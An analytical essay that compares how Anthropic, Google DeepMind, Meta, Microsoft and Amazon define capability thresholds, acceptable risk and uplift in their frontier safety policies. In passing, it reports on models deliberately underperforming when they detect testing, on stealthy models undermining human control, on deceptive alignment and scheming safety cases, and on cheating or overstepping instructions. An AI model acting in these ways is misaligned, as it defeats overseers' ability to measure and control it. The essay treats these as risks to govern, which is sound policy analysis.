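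In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August case on misalignment for METR. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, even an unused veto matters, because reviewers know about it while they write. The policy's rules for a full external review are better because they let reviewers publish their concerns as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

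METR made its most important criticism on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR had read a private version of the report that was worded differently from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested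 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the uncertainty in that estimate, when a small error would have put the company over its own threshold. Anthropic says only that it intends Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", which is too weak a commitment for this omission to breach.

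### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic reaches the research threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also plausibly explain a large part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

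Twice the rate means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, for a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Because gains multiply, a year at twice the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling the rate is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR judged that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

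Anthropic has reworded this threshold as its models have come closer to it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down equally, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI dramatically improving itself, which would not be happening if the pace were unchanged. This reasoning is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

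The evidence that Anthropic had reached the threshold is substantial but hard to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided internal benchmark scores, model-training metrics and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, which it called a subjective estimate.

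Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers accelerate. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

At the start of November, Anthropic's investor prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its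 "overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models.

The day before, Anthropic had said in a safety report that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

Anthropic probably did not breach its policy by taking until November, because the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is. The old policy required Anthropic to act if it could not rule out that a threshold had been met, which is why it activated ASL-3 in 2025. Under that rule, a private report describing it as "plausible" that the company had passed the threshold would have been enough to act on.

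### What the November decision requires

Anthropic's table lists five measures for automated research:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development, with AI systems checking them for problems such as suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- systematic assessments of whether its models are aligned;
- internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties together;
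- Risk Reports on the results, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The policy sets no deadline for any of them, so a delay would be hard to call a breach. Some work began before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the red-teaming goal on 6 October, almost three months early. For that goal, Anthropic built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bounties that ran from April to September. The Roadmap goal was to match or exceed the bounty hunters on chemical and biological weapons, whereas the policy requires doing better than them. The comparison covered only the classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic made the assessment itself.

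The next Risk Report will have to discuss the crossing of the threshold and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets the matching recommendation. Under that recommendation, a developer should argue, among other things, that even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its security standard.

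Anthropic must get a full external review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If the November statement means that the company has met the threshold only through its expectations about future models, it could say that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. A reader could disagree, because Anthropic writes that the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, and because the list of five measures includes outside review without any condition about redactions. A heavily redacted report in February with no outside review would be the strongest case yet that Anthropic had breached its new policy.

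Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. In an appendix, it commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It must then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

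The appendix does not require a delay in the intermediate case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision open.

### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

Anthropic justifies this gap by pointing to a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can achieve what all of them could achieve together. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

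The charge that Anthropic broke a promise rests on the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Such a commitment is meant to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. Employees, customers and governments may have relied on it, and Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared had come about.

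Anthropic did not breach the policy, in the narrow sense, by rewriting it. The old text allowed changes with the board's approval, and the company announced this one openly. Withdrawing the promise early was also more honest than keeping it until a model was ready and then finding a reason to release. But people who trusted the company because of the old wording have a fair complaint, even if every version of the policy allowed changes.

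The collective-action argument explains less of the change than Anthropic suggests. Version 2.2 already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had passed a threshold or was about to, although Anthropic now describes its old policy as requiring acceptable absolute risk whatever other developers did. It could have kept the general promise and used this exception when needed. Its best reply is that the exception might have come too late to help, since a company that paused until a careless competitor had reached the dangerous level, or was about to, could have lost its lead.

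The new rule also doesn't solve the problem that Anthropic describes. Suppose three developers in a close race all adopt the rules in Anthropic's appendix, and none can yet make a strong argument for safety. None has to delay, because none has a clear lead or can point to competitors that are all safe. Yet all three might have preferred everyone to delay. Anthropic recognises that individual policies cannot fix this and wants outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's case.

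GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously sides with Anthropic in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything in return. In its view, whether the change is good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

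Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of the reports but changed his mind after the August edition, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst without saying so. The contractor gap supports that assumption, since Anthropic published an embarrassing failure that nobody else had found. But the sentence about a factor of two counts against it, because the public learned of the private doubts only after METR had read both versions.

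## Google DeepMind: risk reduced to an "acceptable level"

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, allows the company to release a dangerous Gemini model once an internal body has determined that the remaining risk is "acceptable". It was the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July, and the company's October report on Gemini 4 Argon still uses a category that version 3.1 introduced, so this version is probably still in force.

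Google DeepMind never gives a value for "acceptable". It lists factors its staff may weigh, including how dangerous other companies' models already are. OpenAI and Anthropic say which officers make the final decision, but Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

### From inherent risk to acceptance

The framework divides the work into five steps:

1. Risk identification: staff decide which severe harms the company's models could contribute to.
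2. Inherent risk assessment: before the first external release of a new frontier model, they test what it could do without safeguards.
3. Risk mitigation: they add deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, and security for the model's weights.
4. Residual risk assessment: they test how well the safeguards work. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case.
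5. Risk acceptance determination: the governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Critical Capability Levels are the framework's main capability thresholds. Each comes with a recommended level of security, modelled on RAND's scale.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
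| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of added harm | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

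Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One level covers smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind does not quantify "significant" or "severe" harm, whereas OpenAI does quantify severe harm.

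A model that reaches none of these levels automatically counts as acceptable. Much therefore depends on the capability tests. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level to get early warning. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they find the risk still acceptable and the level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it is sensible when the alert came too early, but this option means that passing an alert threshold commits the company to little beyond an assessment.

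When a model reaches a misuse level, Google DeepMind must find the safeguards adequate before an external release, but further training and internal use depend only on the security condition. For AI research and misalignment, the company must also find the safeguards adequate before "high-risk" internal uses, such as having the model build Google's own security systems.

### What fills the word "acceptable"

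For misuse, Google DeepMind bases its judgement on "considerations such as" these:

- how effective the safeguards are;
- the scope of the deployment;
- what capabilities and safeguards other public models have;
- how often related events have happened, and how severe they were.

The list has no weights, and "such as" leaves room for other considerations. In the invented biology example, two of fifty specialists got partial help from the safeguarded model. Google DeepMind could find that result unacceptable for a public release. It could accept the same result if only a few vetted laboratories had access, if a competitor's public model already provided the whole procedure, or if there were few signs that anyone had tried to misuse such models. The text would also allow the opposite conclusion in each case.

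Google DeepMind writes that safeguards need not be as strong if data suggest that people are unlikely to attempt to misuse models at that capability level. But no such data exist for the first model to reach a level, so past incidents are a weak guide for the releases that matter most. A year without incidents after that model's release might mean that few people want to cause this kind of harm, or that those who do have not yet learned how to use the model.

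The lists for AI research and misalignment omit the factor about other companies' models, with good reason. A would-be poisoner who can use a competitor's model gains little from Gemini. But if a Gemini model sabotages Google's own systems, it doesn't matter that another company's model could have sabotaged that company's systems.

In a note after the acceptance rules, Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it calls proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. It says staff should consider the safeguard and its effects together, in proportion to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

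The mention of innovation suggests that proportionality takes account of a safeguard's drawbacks, such as the model refusing harmless questions, though it may only mean that small dangers call for small precautions. If drawbacks do count, the acceptable level can differ between two equally dangerous models because safeguards have greater drawbacks for one than for the other. Unlike the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", the note does not require the burden of further safeguards to be grossly disproportionate before the company can stop adding them.

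The recommended security levels show how the company does this balancing. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, it recommends level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, though it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model. Its reasons are that automated defences might limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would have "costs to innovation". For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4 even though the costs may be substantial. The framework explains these choices, but it has no comparable reasoning about how much misuse risk may remain after safeguards.

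Google DeepMind never states a limit on acceptable risk, but other parts of the text suggest one. A model below every capability level is acceptable without further argument, so one might expect safeguards to reduce a more capable model's risk to what a model just below the level would pose without them. The glossary fits this reading, because it describes the capability levels as determining the acceptable levels of risk. Experts could argue about whether a release met this standard. But Google DeepMind's factors would allow it to accept much more risk than that, for example because a competitor's model was worse.

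### An acceptable increase in likelihood

The company comes closest to defining an "acceptable level" when it explains how the governance function judges safeguards before an external release. The function will consider them adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level.

This limits marginal risk rather than absolute risk. It also applies to one deployment at a time, so it does not prevent risk creep over a series of releases.

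The sentence mentions likelihood but not severity, which can matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. If a new model helps the attackers choose a pathogen that kills 100,000, but doesn't make an attack more likely, expected deaths rise to ten a year. Google DeepMind could reasonably answer that an attack with 100,000 deaths has become more likely, and that this is the harm it would assess. Its misuse capability levels avoid the problem because they refer to "expected harm", which combines likelihood with severity.

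The capability levels also use a different baseline. In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines added harm in the misuse levels as harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". That baseline does not change as the industry advances, so Google DeepMind cannot argue that a model falls below the weapons level because a competitor's model is just as helpful. However, it may take competitors' models into account when it assesses residual risk.

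Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the weapons level after a competitor has released an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Google DeepMind still has to add safeguards and write a safety case, because the baseline is fixed. But it can argue in the safety case that modest safeguards are enough, since an attacker would probably use the competitor's model anyway. The framework accepts this reasoning almost explicitly, stating that the marginal risk from Google DeepMind's own release "is likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

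Using both baselines has some merit. The fixed one ensures that somebody examines every dangerous model, and the comparison with competitors keeps the company from claiming that its safeguards prevent harm that would happen anyway. In the framework's own example, the competitor's safeguards are also less effective than Google DeepMind's, which suggests that the company means to do better than the weakest developer, though it does not promise to. It also doesn't have to tell the public when a competitor's model has influenced its decision, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both promise some disclosure when they rely on such comparisons.

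### Three routes to acceptable security

The second condition for a model at a misuse or AI research level concerns theft of its weights. Google DeepMind can satisfy it in any of three ways:

- The model's security reaches the recommended level.
- The company "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.
- The company assesses that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

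Google DeepMind follows the goals and principles of RAND's scale rather than its concrete measures, and expects the measures at each level to change, so even the recommended level is not a fixed checklist. An expert with access to Google's systems could still assess whether the measures meet a goal such as stopping a well-resourced criminal group.

The finding of adequacy is much more flexible. If every developer protected its models at level 2, Google DeepMind could judge level 2 adequate for a model for which it recommends level 4, because it would match the rest of the industry. Every other developer could reason the same way. The company argues that its recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. This is partly true, since a thief who fails at Google may succeed elsewhere, but it lets each company justify weak security by pointing to the others'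 failure to improve.

The route through open release makes sense for a model whose weights Google intends to publish, as it does with its Gemma models, because securing weights is pointless if anyone can download them. The text doesn't restrict the route to such models, although that is surely the intention. Nor does it include a method for comparing the benefits with the risks. The separate condition on deployment safeguards should prevent the worst use of this route, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework. Presumably both conditions must hold, but they are listed without an "and" or an "or".

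Some situations would fail all three. Suppose a closed model can automate AI research and has level 2 security, while competitors protect similar models at level 4. If Google DeepMind's own reviewers conclude that its security is inadequate and that the model is too dangerous to publish, the condition fails. But if they honestly conclude that level 2 is adequate, the condition holds, because matching other companies is only an example of how to reach that conclusion. However bad the security is, the condition fails only if the company judges it inadequate or never makes a judgement.

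A theft would therefore not prove that Google DeepMind had broken its commitment. If criminals stole the weights of a Gemini model and posted them online, the security failure would be obvious, but the company could reply that it had mistakenly assessed the security as adequate.

### From "minimised" to "appropriate" to "acceptable"

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, summarises it in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* as a set of protocols for finding and mitigating severe risks in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, this version also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ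 from its developer's.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes a version of the framework that required a safety case to show that risks were "minimised to an acceptable level", and required a governance body to approve the safety case before general release. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 define a safety case in different words, so the quoted wording probably comes from version 2.0. A company that minimises a risk only to an acceptable level can stop at the same point as one that reduces it to that level, although "minimised" sounds more demanding.

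Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". That version (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced a summary of acceptance criteria, which version 3.1 reworded.

| Question | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model at a misuse level acceptable? | "if, for example", the listed conditions hold | "if" the listed conditions hold |
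| How far must safeguards reduce the risk? | To "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" | To "an acceptable level" |
| What might good test results suggest? | That the risk is substantially lower than without safeguards | That attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards |
| Which internal uses count for AI research? | Large-scale ones | High-risk ones |
| Are there acceptance criteria for misalignment? | No | Yes |

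Removing "for example" was an improvement, because the conditions in version 3.0 were only illustrations, and Google DeepMind could have accepted a model on other grounds without contradicting itself. Version 3.0 was also circular, because whether the risk had reached an "appropriate" level depended partly on whether safeguards had reduced it to an "acceptable" one.

Version 3.1 also gives a better example of good test results, in which tests suggest that attackers are unlikely to succeed at all. The earlier example was a substantially lower risk. Safeguards that halve a very large risk would fit that description, even though attackers might still get past them half the time. The new wording is still only an example, and it doesn't put a number on "unlikely".

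Under the new misalignment criteria, Google DeepMind can accept a model at the stealth level if safeguards make the risk acceptable, or if it finds the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second option, which the misuse criteria lack, allows it to release a model that can evade oversight if the model seems disinclined to do so. The evidence for that would come largely from the model's behaviour, so Stein-Perlman's objection to OpenAI's tests for misaligned models applies here too.

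An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard. It criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as reliant on internal judgement with little external accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but does not name a committee or an officer. Critics would therefore have to identify the decision-makers before they could show that those people did not believe their own conclusion.

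### The report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), published on 30 September. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers. The framework allows for this sequence, because a small private release may pose less risk than a public one. It doesn't specify what has to change before the company moves from a private release to a public one.

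Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is the latest full report on a Gemini model. It covers much more than misuse, with at least thirty pages on loss of control, including an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

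For misuse, the report covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation separately, with threat models, capability tests, independent outside testing and a conclusion for each. The weapons part also considers whether the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. This matters because, under the framework's rules, a model that underperformed enough would fall below every capability level and automatically count as acceptable.

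These capability assessments take up about 34 pages. The chapter on how well the misuse safeguards work takes up eight. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, it separately evaluates the safeguards' coverage and their resistance to attack. Five earlier pages describe the safeguards, which include monitoring, action against accounts and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, but these fit the reliance on capability thresholds that Ziosi and colleagues found across the industry.

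The report's conclusions also follow the capability levels. On AI research, its main finding is "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. If that is right, Argon has not reached the acceleration level, and Google DeepMind does not need to ask how much of that risk remains after safeguards. But the framework sets the level at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure. If AI had made Google's progress one and a half times as fast, readers could disagree about whether that was substantial, whereas Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would at least settle that case.

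The framework sets no result that the safeguard evaluations must reach, which is also a limitation of OpenAI's tests of Astra. A reader can still use the evaluations of Argon to compare it with later models or to look for weaknesses.

A published safety case would give critics more to examine, since it has to connect the evidence to the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, reviews one that Google DeepMind published, which argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developer. The reviewers found new concerns that materially affected the scope of the argument. Their review shows that outsiders can test the company's reasoning without access to its systems, even if they can't show that the company broke a rule.

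In its framework, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to publish safety cases or any other report. It "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model whose residual risk the company has found acceptable would presumably not meet that description, so the commitment doesn't cover the decisions outsiders would most want to check.

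In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short public account of how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises to governments, including the Seoul promise of public transparency. Google later published the card.

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October 2026 as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November, lists a card for Argon but none for Carbon. The missing card does not breach the framework, and Google may have assessed Carbon without publishing the results. If Carbon comes from the same foundational training run as Argon, the framework treats it as a version of the same model. Carbon would then need a new capability assessment only if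 Google DeepMind believed that its added abilities could materially undermine the case for accepting Argon.

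## Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: uplift relative to a baseline

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, like much of the industry, judge a model largely by how much it adds to what people can already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes most published thresholds for biological weapons as variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise, "compared to other available resources". The answer depends on which resources count as available, because a model may help far more than a search engine but only slightly more than a rival's chatbot.

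### "Uniquely enable": Meta's 2025 wording

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it gives threat scenarios that describe how an attacker could cause it. It then sorts models into three tiers.

| Tier | What the model does | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development until it finds adequate safeguards |
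| High | Gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Withhold the model and add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release |

Under Meta's definition, a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a competitor release equally capable models on the same day, and either one could guide a novice through making a weapon. An attacker who could not use one would use the other, so neither model uniquely enables the attack. Both companies could truthfully report that they had no critical model, although the attack was impossible before the two releases.

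An earlier and a later model might both still count as high. But Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the comparison group to use "existing AI models", so the later model could fall into the moderate tier because the earlier one was already public. Meta also conceded in a footnote that the science could not yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Senior staff approved the final assessment, so whether uplift was significant was a matter of judgement.

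Meta could even move a model out of the critical tier by revising the framework. If a model seemed to enable a threat scenario, staff would look for other barriers to the catastrophe and, if they found one, add it as a new scenario and reassess the model. This makes some sense, because an attacker who can make a pathogen but cannot spread it has not caused a catastrophe, but it let Meta change a threshold after a model had crossed it.

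### "Substantially contribute": the 2026 replacement

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this text on 7 April 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. More models should meet this test, because a model can be a material factor without being indispensable. Meta also deleted the sentence about "this particular model".

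At the same time, Meta changed its response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its response to a high model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The second change is smaller than it looks, since the 2025 text already included an instruction to reduce a high model's risk to moderate. Under the current text, Meta deploys a high or critical model only if safeguards reduce its risk "to that of a moderate or lower model". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

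Read literally, Meta's standard for a moderate model is demanding, because the model must be unable to contribute substantially to any threat scenario. If a poisoner gets material help from Meta's model, the model has contributed, even if a competitor's model would have helped just as much.

Meta's evidence may not match that reading, because its framework has two baselines. To decide which outcomes to guard against, Meta asks what attackers could achieve "without access to general-purpose AI", but in its uplift studies the comparison group may still use existing AI models. Staff might find no difference between Meta's model and a competitor's, and conclude that Meta's does not substantially contribute, even if a comparison with a search engine would have shown a large effect. Meta does not specify in the framework which comparison takes priority.

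Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta publishes some pass marks. In cybersecurity, a model counts as moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For safeguards against biological weapons, Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent under a typical range of attacks.

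The second figure is low. A model could give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the test requests when under attack and still meet it. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise of "strong additional evidence" that safeguards withstand attacks. However, the test is only one of Meta's criteria, and Meta may raise the pass mark for more dangerous models. Publishing a pass mark also lets critics check Meta's releases against it. If Meta reported a score of 70 per cent without attacks and released the model anyway, they could point to the conflict, though Meta could reply that it had called the example illustrative.

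Meta has applied the new framework to at least two releases. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) concludes that safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) uses the framework's terms. It rates the model as high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and "moderate or lower" afterwards. The July wording is easier to challenge because Meta has defined "moderate or lower" but not "acceptable".

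### What Microsoft and Amazon require

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Before release, staff must make the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's "marginal benefits" outweigh any residual risk. Large benefits therefore cannot justify releasing a model whose risk is still high.

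For weapons, the level of risk Microsoft accepts depends on small differences in wording. A model rated medium gives "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat. A model rated high gives "meaningful uplift" to a less skilled person working on a known threat, or to an expert developing a new one. Microsoft rates the model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025 as flawed, but Microsoft would avoid the flaw if its second round of tests included serious attacks.

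Microsoft's executives make the final decision and must also assess whether staff made "a good faith attempt" to determine the model's capabilities and mitigate its risks. This requirement resembles the good-faith test for satisfaction clauses in contract law. Microsoft has not yet set acceptance criteria for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in early 2025. A model crosses the framework's weapons threshold if it gives "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Amazon then withholds the model until it has "appropriate" safeguards. The framework's one example of an appropriate safeguard is stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability.

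| Question | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a dangerous model fit for release? | When its risk matches that of a "moderate or lower" model | When its risk is low or medium and its marginal benefits outweigh the rest | When it has "appropriate" safeguards |
| Compared with what? | A world without general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI models in uplift studies | Tools available now, including open-weights models | Other public research and tools, such as internet search |
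| Who decides? | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership |

Microsoft has a reason to single out open-weights models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. Amazon does not say whether the "tools" in its baseline include a rival's chatbot.

### How researchers measure uplift

The invented biology trial in the first section was a simple uplift study. Real ones work much like drug trials. Researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attackers in a threat scenario and randomly divide them into two groups. The control group gets a baseline set of tools, and the other group gets the same tools plus the model. Researchers report the uplift as a difference or a ratio between the two groups' results.

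The control group's tools set the baseline. In the invented trial, volunteers scored 25 per cent with a search engine and 60 per cent with the new model. If the developer adds a third group that uses a rival's model and scores 50 per cent, the new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over the search engine but only 10 over the rival's model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble a method for building viruses from genetic material. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. In the group with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

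Those percentages represent four and five people. By a standard approximation, such small counts are consistent with anything from the completion rate falling by more than three-quarters to it almost tripling. The researchers also pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with the models started tasks more readily and got further through the procedures. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

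Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds on longer coding tasks. Participants with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.9. The first group was very small, and most people in the second completed only one task.

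The two studies are compatible, because models can greatly improve a novice's answers without giving the novice manual skill or the ability to recognize healthy cells. But a developer that wanted to report low uplift could choose the laboratory trial, and a critic who wanted to show high uplift could choose the computer tasks. AI models have become much more capable since both studies, so neither result sets an upper limit on what current models can do.

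Amazon commissioned a much larger study of its Nova 2.0 Lite model, with nearly 800 participants. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside firm Nemesys Insights placed the model below the overall weapons threshold. But the firm found "a meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

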